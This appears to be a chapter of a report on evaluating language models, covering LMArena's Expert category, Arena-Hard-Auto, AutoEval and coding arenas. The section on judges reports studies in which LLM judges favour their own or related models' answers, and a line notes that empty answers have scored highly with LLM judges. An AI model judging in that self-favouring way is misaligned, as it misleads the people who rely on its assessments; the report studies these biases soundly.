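Arena's best evidence for the Expert category comes from December 2025. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, the company compared the overall and Expert scores of 139 models that had at least 1,300 points, with style control applied to both. It called the difference the Expert Advantage:

Expert Advantage = Expert score − overall score

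Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest gain on expert prompts, scoring 1,545 on them and 1,460 overall, a difference of +85. xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1,440 on expert prompts and 1,465 overall, a difference of −25. LMArena presented the pair as proof that models with similar overall scores can have very different Expert scores.

With a filter this strict, a 5-point gap has to grow to about 21 points, and 105 points is far more than that. There are three reasons for caution, though.

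The Expert scores are based on few votes. LMArena's comparison gives neither vote counts nor intervals, but both can be estimated from other Arena data. On 5 December 2025, Arena's overall table listed an xAI model with 1,463 points and 14,324 votes and an Anthropic model with 1,462 points and 8,733 votes, almost certainly the Grok and Opus models in the comparison. If 5.5% of those votes were on expert prompts, Grok had about 790 and Opus about 480. In Arena's French category that month, a model with 425 votes had an interval of ±31 and one with 1,111 votes had ±21. Opus and Grok would therefore have had intervals of about ±30 on expert prompts, and the gap between them an interval of about ±40. That puts the true gap somewhere between 65 and 145 points, an imprecise estimate but clearly above zero.

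LMArena also chose the pair because it was extreme. Even if expert prompts made no difference to any of the 139 models, random errors of this size would produce a highest Expert Advantage of about +40. Opus's +85 is too large to be chance alone, though chance probably accounts for part of it. Grok's −25 could be due to chance alone.

Finally, the two scores come from separate fits, so subtracting one from the other is only meaningful if both scales have the same zero point and the same spread. A different zero point would raise or lower every model's Expert Advantage equally and leave the 105-point gap unchanged. A different spread is a bigger problem because, if scores were more spread out on expert prompts, strong models would get a positive Expert Advantage and weak ones a negative one, even if none were especially suited to expert work. LMArena's results partly fit that pattern, since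 recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained while GPT-4o and Google's small Gemma models lost. LMArena labels the Expert scores "adjusted" in its charts but doesn't explain the adjustment, so readers can't tell whether it corrects for a wider spread or causes one.

Stretching cannot explain the reversal between Opus and Grok, however, because two models that start level would stay level. Later votes also support the reversal. On Arena's leaderboard of November 2026, Opus 4.5 is 15 places above Grok 4.1 overall, 44 places above it on hard prompts and 42 places above it on software prompts. Both of these categories are much larger than Expert, so Opus 4.5 does seem to be the better model for difficult technical questions.

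### What the Expert filter does for the leaders as a group

The typical model moved much less than Opus. LMArena divided the 139 models into 42 that reason at length before they answer, called thinking models, and 97 that do not. The median Expert Advantage was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others. With intervals of about ±30, a shift of 15 points is weak evidence about any one model, but medians over dozens of models are more reliable. Reasoning before answering appears to help on expert prompts, but not always, since the thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained 52 points and the ordinary version gained 85.

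LMArena reported the Expert Advantage of four leading models of the time. For two of them, the overall scores below come from Arena's table of 5 December 2025. The leading Google model in that table is almost certainly Gemini 3 Pro, and the leading Anthropic model is almost certainly the thinking version of Opus 4.5.

| Model | Overall score | Expert Advantage | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 | +9 | 1,500 |
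| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 1,471 | +52 | 1,523 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | −25 | 1,440 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | +85 | 1,545 |

The gap between the best and worst of the four models grows from 31 points to 105, or 3.4 times. That is much more than in the Hard category, but a filter this strict requires 4.3 times. Some of the increase also comes from random error in the Expert scores.

Counting the pairs of models whose score intervals do not overlap gives a similar result. On the full leaderboard, where the intervals are ±7 or ±8, three of the six pairs are separate, because Gemini 3 Pro is separated from each of the other three models. On expert prompts, where the intervals are ±30, Grok 4.1 is clearly separated from the two versions of Opus, and a third pair is borderline. The order of the models changes so much that the Expert category is better understood as a measure of something else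 than as a more precise version of the same ranking.

Four models are too few to show how well the category works, and these were among the most noteworthy of 139. A better test would use the whole top ten of the current Expert table. To beat the full leaderboard of November 2026, those ten models would have to span about 110 points. Anyone can check this in the archive of past leaderboards that Arena released in April 2026, which gives the category and date of every entry. The calculation should compare the same ten models in both tables, once using the overall leaders and once using the Expert leaders, since each list favours one of the tables.

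### Whose idea of difficulty the filter applies

Filtering for difficulty also changes the mix of subjects. Programming is already the largest topic on the site. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) groups the prompts in an LMArena dataset into 400 topics and classifies about 30% of the prompts as programming and software. The criteria for hardness favour such prompts, because a request for working code is nearly always specific, technical and practical. Arena does not publish how much its categories overlap, but if every software vote of November 2026 also counted as hard, software would make up 69% of the Hard category.

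When Arena compared its category leaderboards in 2024, the hard, coding and mathematics rankings resembled each other more than any of them resembled the creative-writing ranking. OpenAI's o1-mini did well on hard and mathematical prompts but poorly on creative ones, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did well in creative writing but had a weakness in coding. Keeping only hard prompts therefore favors a company whose models are good at programming, even if another company's models are better at difficult questions about history or law. Arena noted that the differences between categories were fairly small in 2024. An operator who wants to measure difficulty and not programming can rank models on the hard prompts within each field and then average across fields, but the smaller fields will have very few votes.

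The labeller's mistakes can have a similar effect. Even DeepSeek-V3 missed 40% of the prompts that the larger models labelled hard, and about a fifth of the prompts it labelled hard did not meet their standard. Random mistakes would only blur the difference between hard and easy prompts. But a labeller may detect difficulty more easily in a page of code than in a two-line question about contract law, and then the missing prompts will come mostly from certain fields. LMArena's test can't rule this out, because its reference labels also come from language models, which may make the same mistakes. A few hundred prompts labelled by people who work in each field would show whether the problem is serious.

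A labeller that reads only the prompt cannot directly favour a particular model. Arena's original rule for its Coding category looked for code in the answers as well as in the prompt, so a battle could qualify because one of the models replied with code. A model that wrote code when nobody asked for it could therefore bring its own defeats into the coding ranking. An operator can avoid this by assigning the label before any model has answered.

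### A hard question does not make its asker a good judge

Voters in the text arena judge answers to their own prompts, according to *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for one of the site's datasets. This is an advantage for everyday requests, because a tenant knows best whether a letter to their landlord has the right tone. But it can be a weakness when the question is hard, because a student may miss a false step in a proof they asked for.

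Voters' mistakes on hard prompts can cancel out the benefit of the filter. Suppose the stronger of two models gives the better answer to 55% of ordinary prompts and 70% of hard ones. Suppose also that voters choose the better answer 90% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 60% of the time on hard ones, and otherwise vote for the worse one. The stronger model then gets 54% of the votes on both kinds of prompt.

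| Prompts and voters | Stronger model gives the better answer | Voters recognise the better answer | Votes for the stronger model | Gap in arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, ordinary voters | 55% | 90% | 54% | 28 points |
| Hard prompts, ordinary voters | 70% | 60% | 54% | 28 points |
| Hard prompts, expert voters | 70% | 90% | 66% | 115 points |

The models differ much more in the second row than in the first, but the votes come out the same. The filter selects prompts that separate the models better, but the voters on those prompts are worse at judging the answers. If the voters could assess the answers, the same prompts would put the models 115 points apart.

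Something like this may be happening in the Hard category, where first and tenth place are as close together as on the full leaderboard. But the scores would look the same if most of these prompts were too easy for the leading models, or if the models were about equally good at hard problems. To find out, an operator could have specialists rejudge a few hundred of the category's past battles. If the specialists often agree on a winner that the original voter missed, the voters are the problem, and stricter filtering will not help. If the specialists cannot choose either, the prompts are too easy or the models are equal, and harder prompts are worth trying before paying for expert voters.

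## Building a fixed test from difficult arena prompts

To build a fixed test, developers take a few hundred difficult prompts from an arena's archive, have every model answer them, and use an LLM judge instead of human voters to compare the answers. A laboratory can rate a model this way before releasing it. The best-known example is Arena-Hard-Auto, which the researchers behind Chatbot Arena released in April 2024 and rebuilt a year later.

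### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues made the test with BenchBuilder, which selects prompts without anyone having to read them. They began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. Software then converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped prompts with similar numbers into about 4,000 topics.

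GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt for hardness, using the seven criteria that also define the Hard Prompts category. BenchBuilder discarded every prompt that scored below six and every topic whose average score was below five.

| Topic | Topic's average | Example prompt | Its score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 2.7 | "Yo, what up my brother" | 0 | discarded |
| US presidents | 3.2 | Who was president in 1975 | 4 | discarded |
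| Physics problems | 5.0 | An accelerating aeroplane's final speed and the force on it | 6 | eligible |
| Image processing | 5.5 | A program that counts the faces in each frame of a video | 7 | eligible |

More than 500 topics remained. The researchers picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each, so every chosen topic counts equally, however often visitors ask about it. In the Hard Prompts category, popular topics dominate. The test uses the same criteria as that category, so it has the same weaknesses. It leans towards technical work, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and it lets in textbook exercises like the aeroplane problem.

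The labelling cost about $500. Llama-3-70B could have done it for about $45, and a test built from its labels worked nearly as well.

### From verdicts to a score

The judge compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt. In the first version, the baseline was GPT-4-0314 and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. The judge writes its own answer first, then reads the other two and chooses one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". Because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, it compares every pair in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model.

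The Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into strengths, and the leaderboard reports each model's estimated chance of beating the baseline. The fit changes little here, because when a model has only met the baseline, its fitted chance of winning equals its average result. The weight given to a clear win has a larger effect. Suppose a model receives 1,000 verdicts: 250 much better, 350 slightly better, 200 equal, 150 slightly worse and 50 much worse.

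| How the verdicts count | Calculation | Score | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five evenly spaced marks from 1 to 0 | 650 / 1,000 | 65% | 108 points |
| Clear and slight wins count the same | 700 / 1,000 | 70% | 147 points |
| Clear wins and losses count three times | 1,200 / 1,600 | 75% | 191 points |

Arena-Hard-Auto penalises large losses more than small ones. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that introduced the test, reports that this helps to separate models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of June 2024, scored 79% on the test's own leaderboard but 67% in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a catalogue entry for the same test, apparently because the catalogue uses evenly spaced marks. A lead on this test is therefore not comparable with a lead in arena score, even after conversion to points.

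### How much of the 2024 result came from difficulty

In 2024 Li and colleagues compared the test with MT-Bench and with Arena's votes, using 20 models.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench | Arena's English votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 22.6% | 85.8% |
| Agreement with Arena's English ranking | 90.9% | 26.6% | – |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.09 | – |
| Cost per model | $20 | $10 | very high |

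The paper's best-known figure, 98.6% agreement with human preferences, comes from a comparison with Arena's ranking on hard English prompts, which resemble the test's own. Agreement with Arena's ranking on all English prompts was 90.9%.

With only 500 prompts, the test separated slightly more pairs of models than Arena did with over 10,000 battles per model. This is partly because all models answer the same prompts and the same judge scores them, whereas a different visitor with different tastes judges each arena battle. The judge is also consistent. When LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge one model three times, the scores ranged only from 22.8% to 23.1%. But the confidence intervals don't account for the judge's biases, which affect all three runs alike.

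Li and colleagues also ran the procedure on two random samples of 500 arena prompts, which shows what selecting difficult prompts contributed. For this comparison, the judge evaluated each pair only once.

| | Selected prompts | First random sample | Second random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 80.5% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| Agreement with Arena's ranking | 84.2% | 57.5% | 66.1% |

Random prompts already separated about three times as many pairs of models as MT-Bench, and selecting difficult prompts added only 4 to 6 percentage points. Most of the improvement in separability over MT-Bench must therefore come from the larger number of prompts and the way the judge compares answers. Selecting difficult prompts improved agreement much more, so its main benefit was to bring the ranking of models closer to the voters' own.

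The 20 models also ranged from very strong to very weak. In the paper's full leaderboard, which includes newer models, 27 of the 45 pairs in the top ten (60%) have intervals that don't overlap. The top five models scored between 77.6% and 79.3%, with intervals of about ±2, so the test didn't separate them from one another.

### Why the baseline has to keep up

The test compares two models indirectly, by comparing each with the baseline. If both models beat the baseline on a prompt, that prompt does little to show which is better. As models improve, such prompts make up more of the test, and the scores cluster near 100%.

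The arena-score formula shows how quickly this removes headroom. For a model with a given score against the baseline, the table shows what a model 26 points stronger would score. The last column gives the smallest lead that 500 prompts can detect if each prompt counts as one win or loss and the difference is tested directly.

| Weaker model's score | Score of a model 26 points stronger | Smallest lead that 500 prompts can settle |
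|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.7% | 43 points |
| 80% | 82.3% | 57 points |
| 95% | 95.7% | 116 points |
| 99% | 99.1% | about 420 points |

The five-step verdicts leave some extra room for scores to rise, because a better model can turn slight wins into clear ones. That room also runs out once most wins are clear.

Version 2.0, released in April 2025, has 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, all from the arena. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judges. The new baselines were OpenAI's o3-mini for the difficult prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

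The new baseline, o3-mini, is now old too. The previous one, GPT-4-0314, was 15 months old when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and scored 79% against it. By November 2026 o3-mini was 22 months old, so the leading models probably beat it at least as often. At that win rate, 500 prompts can only distinguish models that are about 57 points or more apart, while the top ten models in Arena's text ranking span 26 points. Version 2.0 is therefore unlikely to rank today's leading models reliably, unless its prompts separate them much more than the votes do.

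An operator can restore some of the test's ability to distinguish the best models by choosing a baseline from among the current leaders and adding prompts. With an evenly matched baseline, confirming a 26-point lead takes about 1,400 prompts, which would cost about $55 per model at the 2024 price. The judge would also have to compare every older model with the new baseline, because scores against different baselines are not comparable.

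Comparing two leading models directly is more efficient, since about 690 decisive verdicts are enough to establish the same lead. But ten models make 45 pairs, so direct comparison is practical only for the few in contention.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

More prompts reduce random error but not the judge's biases, such as scoring an answer partly by who wrote it. When LMSYS launched the test, it scored the same models with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

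| Model | Score with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Score with Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 37.9% | 30.6% |
| Yi-34B | 23.1% | 46.6% |

All three Claude models did better when Claude was the judge. Leniency explains some of the changes. LMSYS found that Claude rarely called one answer much better than another, which pulls the scores of weak models such as Yi-34B towards 50%. But leniency cannot explain why Claude 3 Opus moved further above 50%. The table alone doesn't show which judge was unfair, since GPT-4 Turbo might have underrated Claude's answers. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking had 89% agreement with the ranking from Arena's voters, compared with 67% for Claude's.

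Arena's study of this bias, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September 2026, found that LLM judges pick their own responses 70% more often than humans pick them. If voters picked a model's answers in 50 of 100 battles, the model itself would pick them in 85. That would raise its score by about 300 points, more than ten times the gap between first and tenth place in the text ranking. The ratio cannot hold for every model, because 70% more than 60% would exceed 100%. But even a small fraction of such an effect could decide the order of the leaders.

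A judge may choose its own answer because that answer is better, so comparing its choices with those of human voters helps to identify bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often confused bias with a real difference in quality. They compared nine judges with human experts and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models.

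A judge can also choose its own wrong answer through lack of skill, because a model that gets a difficult question wrong is likely to misjudge other models' answers to it too. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this across 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave clearly higher marks to their own answers in a raw comparison, and two gave clearly lower ones. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

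*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study from November 2026, gives contrary evidence. Eight judges ranked answers from eight models, and every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Answer quality cannot explain that gap, because all the judges ranked the same answers. The gap might arise because each judge applies particular criteria for a good medical answer that its own model's answers tend to meet.

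A judge that misses the errors a model tends to make will overrate that model on a leaderboard, even if the judge has no preference for its own writing. The bias can also favor other companies' models if they were trained on the judge's outputs and picked up its style.

Combining judges from different companies can improve the test. When Li and colleagues averaged the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, separability rose from 87.4% to 89.5% and agreement from 90.9% to 91.5%. Compared with the voters' ranking, Claude models ranked an average of 0.8 places too low with GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.4 places too high with both judges.

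Adding still more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people react to advertising in AI answers, found that five leading judges from five companies agreed more with each other than with three other models. A majority vote of all eight predicted people's choices worse than one small model the researchers had trained on human preferences.

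### Length, layout and confidence

LMSYS tested for length bias by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain in as much detail as possible. Its score rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. Telling it to be chatty also made its answers longer but hardly changed its score. The judges may therefore have been rewarding the added detail, which can be useful to a reader, rather than length itself.

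People also prefer longer answers, so a judge's preference for length should be compared with theirs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators, who preferred the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons. Ten of the judges favoured longer answers more than the annotators did. When the annotators called a tie and a judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer about 69% of the time. Such ties are common between leading models, so a judge can turn a real tie between them into a lead for the wordier one.

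Layout can matter even more. Soumik tested five judges in *Judging the Judges* and measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. The effect of answer order was at most 0.04, so swapping the order of answers, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, corrects one of the smaller biases. Length bias differed between judges: Llama and the Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

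EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports a similar result from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length.

Style control works on a judge's verdicts much as it does on votes. Li and colleagues tested it by prompting Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail.

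| | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without style control | 44.5% | 53.5% |
| With style control | 41.7% | 39.8% |

Without style control, one added instruction raised the score by about 63 points. With it, the detailed answers scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones. But if detailed answers really are more useful, style control removes some of the credit they deserve.

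Li and colleagues concluded that nobody can raise a style-controlled score by changing length or formatting. But the correction covers only length, headings, bold type and lists, so a wrong answer stated confidently may still beat a correct one that admits doubt. In 2024 Feuer and colleagues found that LLM judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety. Researchers have also obtained high scores on tests scored by LLM judges with answers that contain no useful information.

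### AutoEval: predicting the votes

Arena introduced AutoEval on 30 July 2026. It uses a model trained to imitate Arena's voters in place of early votes, and gives new models a provisional rating in under an hour. The leaderboard marks these ratings "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

AutoEval relies on a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the answer's quality. Arena trained it on millions of battles so that the answers people chose would get higher numbers. To rate a new model, AutoEval goes through four steps:

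1. It samples real prompts from recent battles, each with an answer that another model gave.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. Arena's usual ranking method combines these automatic votes with the human votes on all other models.

If the new model's answer scores 1.4 and its opponent's scores 1.0, for example, its probability of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. AutoEval records 0.6 of a win for the new model and 0.4 for its opponent. Because the opponents vary and the prompts are recent, AutoEval avoids Arena-Hard-Auto's ageing baseline and fixed prompts.

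To check the ratings against human votes, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate every model released after that. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the later human ratings, and most AutoEval scores were well within the confidence intervals of the human scores. The reward model also predicted individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena found that those judges perform poorly when both answers are strong.

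As MT-Bench showed, a high rank correlation says little about close rivals, so the head-to-head results for more than 40 models are more useful:

| True gap between two models | AutoEval picks the better one |
|---|---|
| More than 15 points | 100% of the time |
| More than 10 points | over 90% |
| Less than 5 points | the human votes cannot settle the order either |

If the 90% figure includes the pairs more than 15 points apart, all of its errors are among pairs 10 to 15 points apart, so accuracy for those pairs must be below 90%. Most top-ten models in Arena's text ranking are closer together than that. AutoEval can therefore show within an hour that a new model belongs in the top ten, but it cannot reliably determine whether the model is first or fifth.

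More automatic votes would not solve this, because each one repeats the reward model's errors. Arena also notes that voters' expectations change and that the differences between models are becoming subtler, so it has to keep retraining the reward model on recent votes.

AutoEval may be more useful in categories with few votes. A new model with 10,000 votes would have only about 550 in the Expert category, but the reward model can judge its answers to thousands of expert prompts. Arena can choose those prompts, though it would have to check AutoEval's accuracy within each category, because an overall correlation is weak evidence of accuracy in a small one.

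AutoEval can supply votes that a category lacks. But even a reward model that imitated the voters perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so where visitors cannot tell which answer is right, the model needs training data from people who can.

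## Running arenas for coding and web development

Code is easier for voters to judge than most other difficult answers, because a voter who cannot read it can still run it. For example, someone who asks for a chess game and gets two versions can try an illegal move in each to see whether the program allows it. Arenas that run the code let ordinary visitors find faults they would miss by reading it. Coding arenas range from rankings where voters only read code to ones where they use a finished application.

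### Reading code in a chat or an editor

Arena builds its Coding category leaderboard from text battles whose prompts involve code, so it needs no new votes. Both models answer in text, and voters have to copy out a program and run it to find out whether it works. These votes separate the leading models poorly. In the closely related software and IT category, Arena had the top two models only 1 point apart in November 2026.

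Text Arena's coding category is separate from WebDev Arena, an early ranking of models that build web pages. Arena moved the web development leaderboard to a system called Code Arena in November 2025, but Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* treats the coding category as WebDev Arena's new name. Anyone comparing old results with new ones has to check which votes they come from.

Copilot Arena is a free extension that compares models inside the code editor Visual Studio Code. Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena helps rank real world LLM coding abilities* explains that a programmer asks for help with a section of code, gets two suggestions from unnamed models and picks one. The ranking depends on how often users choose each model's suggestions.

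Here the voter is a programmer whose prompt comes from a project they are already working on, so they know what the surrounding code has to do. This gives them some of the knowledge that visitors to a chat site lack, without anyone checking their qualifications. But a few lines in the middle of a file do nothing visible on their own, so the programmer still judges them mostly by reading.

Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, runs a similar arena in its own product and collects more than 40,000 votes a week. No model there wins more than 80% of its battles.

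### Running pages in WebDev Arena

In December 2024, the Chatbot Arena team launched WebDev Arena, its first arena where voters used what the models had made. In *WebDev Arena*, Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how it worked. A visitor typed a request such as "Build a simple chess game", and two models each wrote a web application. The site ran each application in its own small virtual machine and showed the two side by side. The visitor clicked through both and voted.

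By early 2025 the site had 103,096 votes on 25 entries, some of which were the same model with different settings. The top ten entries spanned 261 points. The leader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 117 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would win about 66 of 100 battles between them.

| Vote | WebDev Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Left answer better | 36.6% | 34% |
| Right answer better | 37% | 34% |
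| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both bad | 18% | 16% |

WebDev Arena's share of plain ties was half that of Chatbot Arena, and Vichare and colleagues concluded that differences between web applications are much easier to see. Voters picked a winner about 74% of the time in WebDev Arena, compared with 68% in Chatbot Arena, so collecting a given number of decisive votes took only about 8% fewer battles. The wider gaps between models reduced the number of battles needed by far more than the drop in ties did.

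"Both bad" votes were slightly more common than in ordinary chat. Vichare and colleagues traced many of them to code that didn't compile or that called on software libraries that didn't exist, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was the main source. A "both bad" vote pulls two scores together, as a tie does, but it happens because the task is too hard for both models rather than too easy. Such battles leave room to measure future progress, because they begin to produce winners once one of the models can do the task.

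WebDev Arena ordered models differently from the general leaderboard, as well as separating them by wide gaps. Fourteen of its models also appear in Arena's text ranking of November 2026, and the rank correlation between the two orders is only about 0.52, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The table shows where some of these models placed among the fourteen.

| Model | Place in WebDev Arena | Place in the text ranking |
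|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 13 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 10 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | 12 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, did far better at web pages than at chat, while o1 did far worse at web pages than at chat. The comparison is imperfect because the text votes come from a longer period and Arena applies style control to them, but differences this large suggest that votes in the two arenas reflect different abilities or tastes. WebDev Arena's votes could therefore show which model people preferred for building a web page, but they could not break a tie between two models in chat.

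### From executed programs to whole applications

*BigCodeArena* describes an arena that covers more than web pages. It runs programs for the voter, who can keep debugging them with the models, and some conversations last more than ten turns. Its operators kept 4,731 votes from 14,000 conversations, counting only conversations that had at least two turns and in which someone had run the code. Every model had at least 700 votes, so the ranking covered at most 13 models.

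The filter removes votes from people who judged a program without running it, which is the problem coding arenas are meant to fix. It also discards two-thirds of the conversations, which makes the intervals about 1.7 times as wide by the 1/√f rule. The two-turn condition may also introduce bias. Visitors whose program works at the first attempt have less reason to write again, so the filter can discard conversations in which a model succeeded immediately. An operator could drop the two-turn condition and still require that someone ran the code.

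In November 2025 the operators of WebDev Arena replaced it with Code Arena. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* sets out the new procedure:

1. A visitor asks for an application, such as a text editor with a dark mode.
2. Each model plans the work and uses tools to create, read and edit files.
3. The site records every action and shows the application running while the model builds it.
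4. The visitor tries both applications, can look at their source code, and can ask for changes.
5. The visitor votes, and the site stores the vote with the model's version and response time.

LMArena started the new leaderboard without any of WebDev Arena's votes because the models now worked in a different environment. LMArena gave up a large archive by doing this, but a single fit to both sets of votes would have treated each model as equally strong with and without tools.

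The leaderboard grew from 151,146 votes on 41 models on 12 February (Arena, 2026) to 391,241 votes on 90 models on 19 June (Arena, 2026). In July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), Code Arena added databases, user accounts, connections to other companies' services, and deployment, so that models could build the server side of an application as well as its pages. A separate leaderboard for these full-stack applications followed on 28 July.

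### A spread of 172 points

In mid-September 2026, first and tenth place on Arena's web development leaderboard were 172 points apart. The leader, an OpenAI model that was almost certainly GPT-6 Astra, would win about 73 of 100 battles against the tenth-place model. On the text leaderboard, the leader would win about 54 of 100 against the model in tenth place.

| Leaderboard | First to second place | First to tenth place |
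|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena, early 2025 | 117 points | 261 points |
| Code Arena, February 2026 | 7 points | 125 points |
| Code Arena, September 2026 | 42 points | 172 points |
| Text, software and IT prompts, November 2026 | 1 point | 18 points |
| Text, all prompts, November 2026 | 7 points | 26 points |

This spread reflects real differences between the models, unlike the spread in the French category. In September, separability in Code Arena's top ten was 69%, or 31 of the 45 pairs. It was 30 pairs in February, and 17 in the sample top ten that LMArena published for text in 2025. Code Arena reached this level with few votes, as six of its top ten models in September had fewer than 3,300 each. By the sample-size formula, a 172-point gap takes about a fortieth as many votes to settle as a 26-point gap.

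Much of the spread comes from two exceptional models. The gap between third and tenth place barely changed, from 61 points in February to 59 in September, and most neighbouring models between third and eighth place still have overlapping intervals. The spread will probably jump whenever a laboratory releases an outstanding model and shrink when the others catch up.

As with WebDev Arena, the ranking differs from the one based on chat votes. Google's best model in the September table ranked 20th, 213 points behind the leader. In Arena's text table from the same month, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 13 points behind the leader.

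The gaps between models in Code Arena could be wide because voters see faults more easily in running software, because building an application is harder than answering a question, or because laboratories differ more in how they train models for this work. The software and IT category offers a partial check, since its prompts come from a similar field and its leaders are close together. But many of those prompts ask for an explanation or a short fix, and the models have no tools. To isolate the effect of running the software, an operator could take finished battles and show one group of voters the source code of both applications and another group the running applications. If only the second group agrees on winners, the gaps are wide because voters can run the software.

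### Seven kinds of web development

In May 2026 Arena split its web development leaderboard into seven categories. To create them, it grouped more than 250,000 prompts from five months by what the visitor wanted, then adjusted the groups until each was recognisable to people and had enough prompts to rank models.

- Reference-based design imitates a known product, such as a Windows 95 desktop with windows that the user can drag.
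- Brand, marketing and informational websites include company pages, portfolios and documentation.
- Data and analytics applications include dashboards, trackers and internal tools.
- Consumer products and platforms include shops, chat applications and booking sites.
- Gaming covers browser games with rules and scores.
- Simulations let the user change an input and watch a system respond, as in a physics demonstration.
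- Content creation and editing tools include drawing programs and logo makers.

A prompt can belong to several categories. Reference-based design is the largest, with about 29% of prompts, and simulations account for about 15%.

The ranks of leading models varied by category, though Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking was near the top in all seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did especially well in simulations and games, and Meta's Muse Spark in marketing sites, reference-based design and consumer products. Ranks varied more sharply for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in WebDev Arena a year earlier, when it was among the worst models at games but did much better in other categories.

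Some of these shifts could be chance. A category with 15% of the votes has intervals about 2.6 times as wide as those in the full table, so ±7 becomes ±18. In September, the scores of the models in places 11 to 17 of the full table were within 17 points of each other. A model in that group could move several places in the simulations ranking without being any better or worse at simulations. A gain that appears in several related categories, like Muse Spark's, is somewhat more convincing, although the categories share some prompts.

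Where the shifts are real, the overall ranking depends on what visitors ask for. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B on games and 45% on everything else. If games make up 40% of battles, A wins 51% overall and ranks higher. If their share falls to 20%, A wins 48% and ranks lower, though neither model has changed. Arena reports that games and simulations have lost share to business sites, dashboards and consumer applications. An operator can keep such changes out of the ranking by fixing the weight of each category, or let the weights follow demand and disclose that they do.

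### When a good-looking page wins

A single vote covers everything about an application. LMArena says voters compare many qualities, including functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design, taste and aesthetics. Appearance is part of web development, so a voter can reasonably prefer the more attractive of two working pages. It is a problem, however, when an attractive page wins even though its "export" button does nothing.

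Short requests give appearance more influence on votes. In WebDev Arena, half of all requests were 11 tokens or shorter (a token is a word or part of one). A request such as "Build a game of chess" leaves colours, layout and most features to the model, and the visitor has no list of requirements to check the result against. WebDev Arena also gave every model standing instructions to act as "a great UI/UX designer" and keep a consistent colour palette.

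In the category results, Muse Spark did best on marketing pages and GPT-5.5 on games and simulations, which fits the idea that visual design and logic are different skills. But ranks alone do not show how many votes went to applications that looked better and worked worse. Style control does not solve this, because it corrects for the length and formatting of text, and a web page's appeal depends on much more than that.

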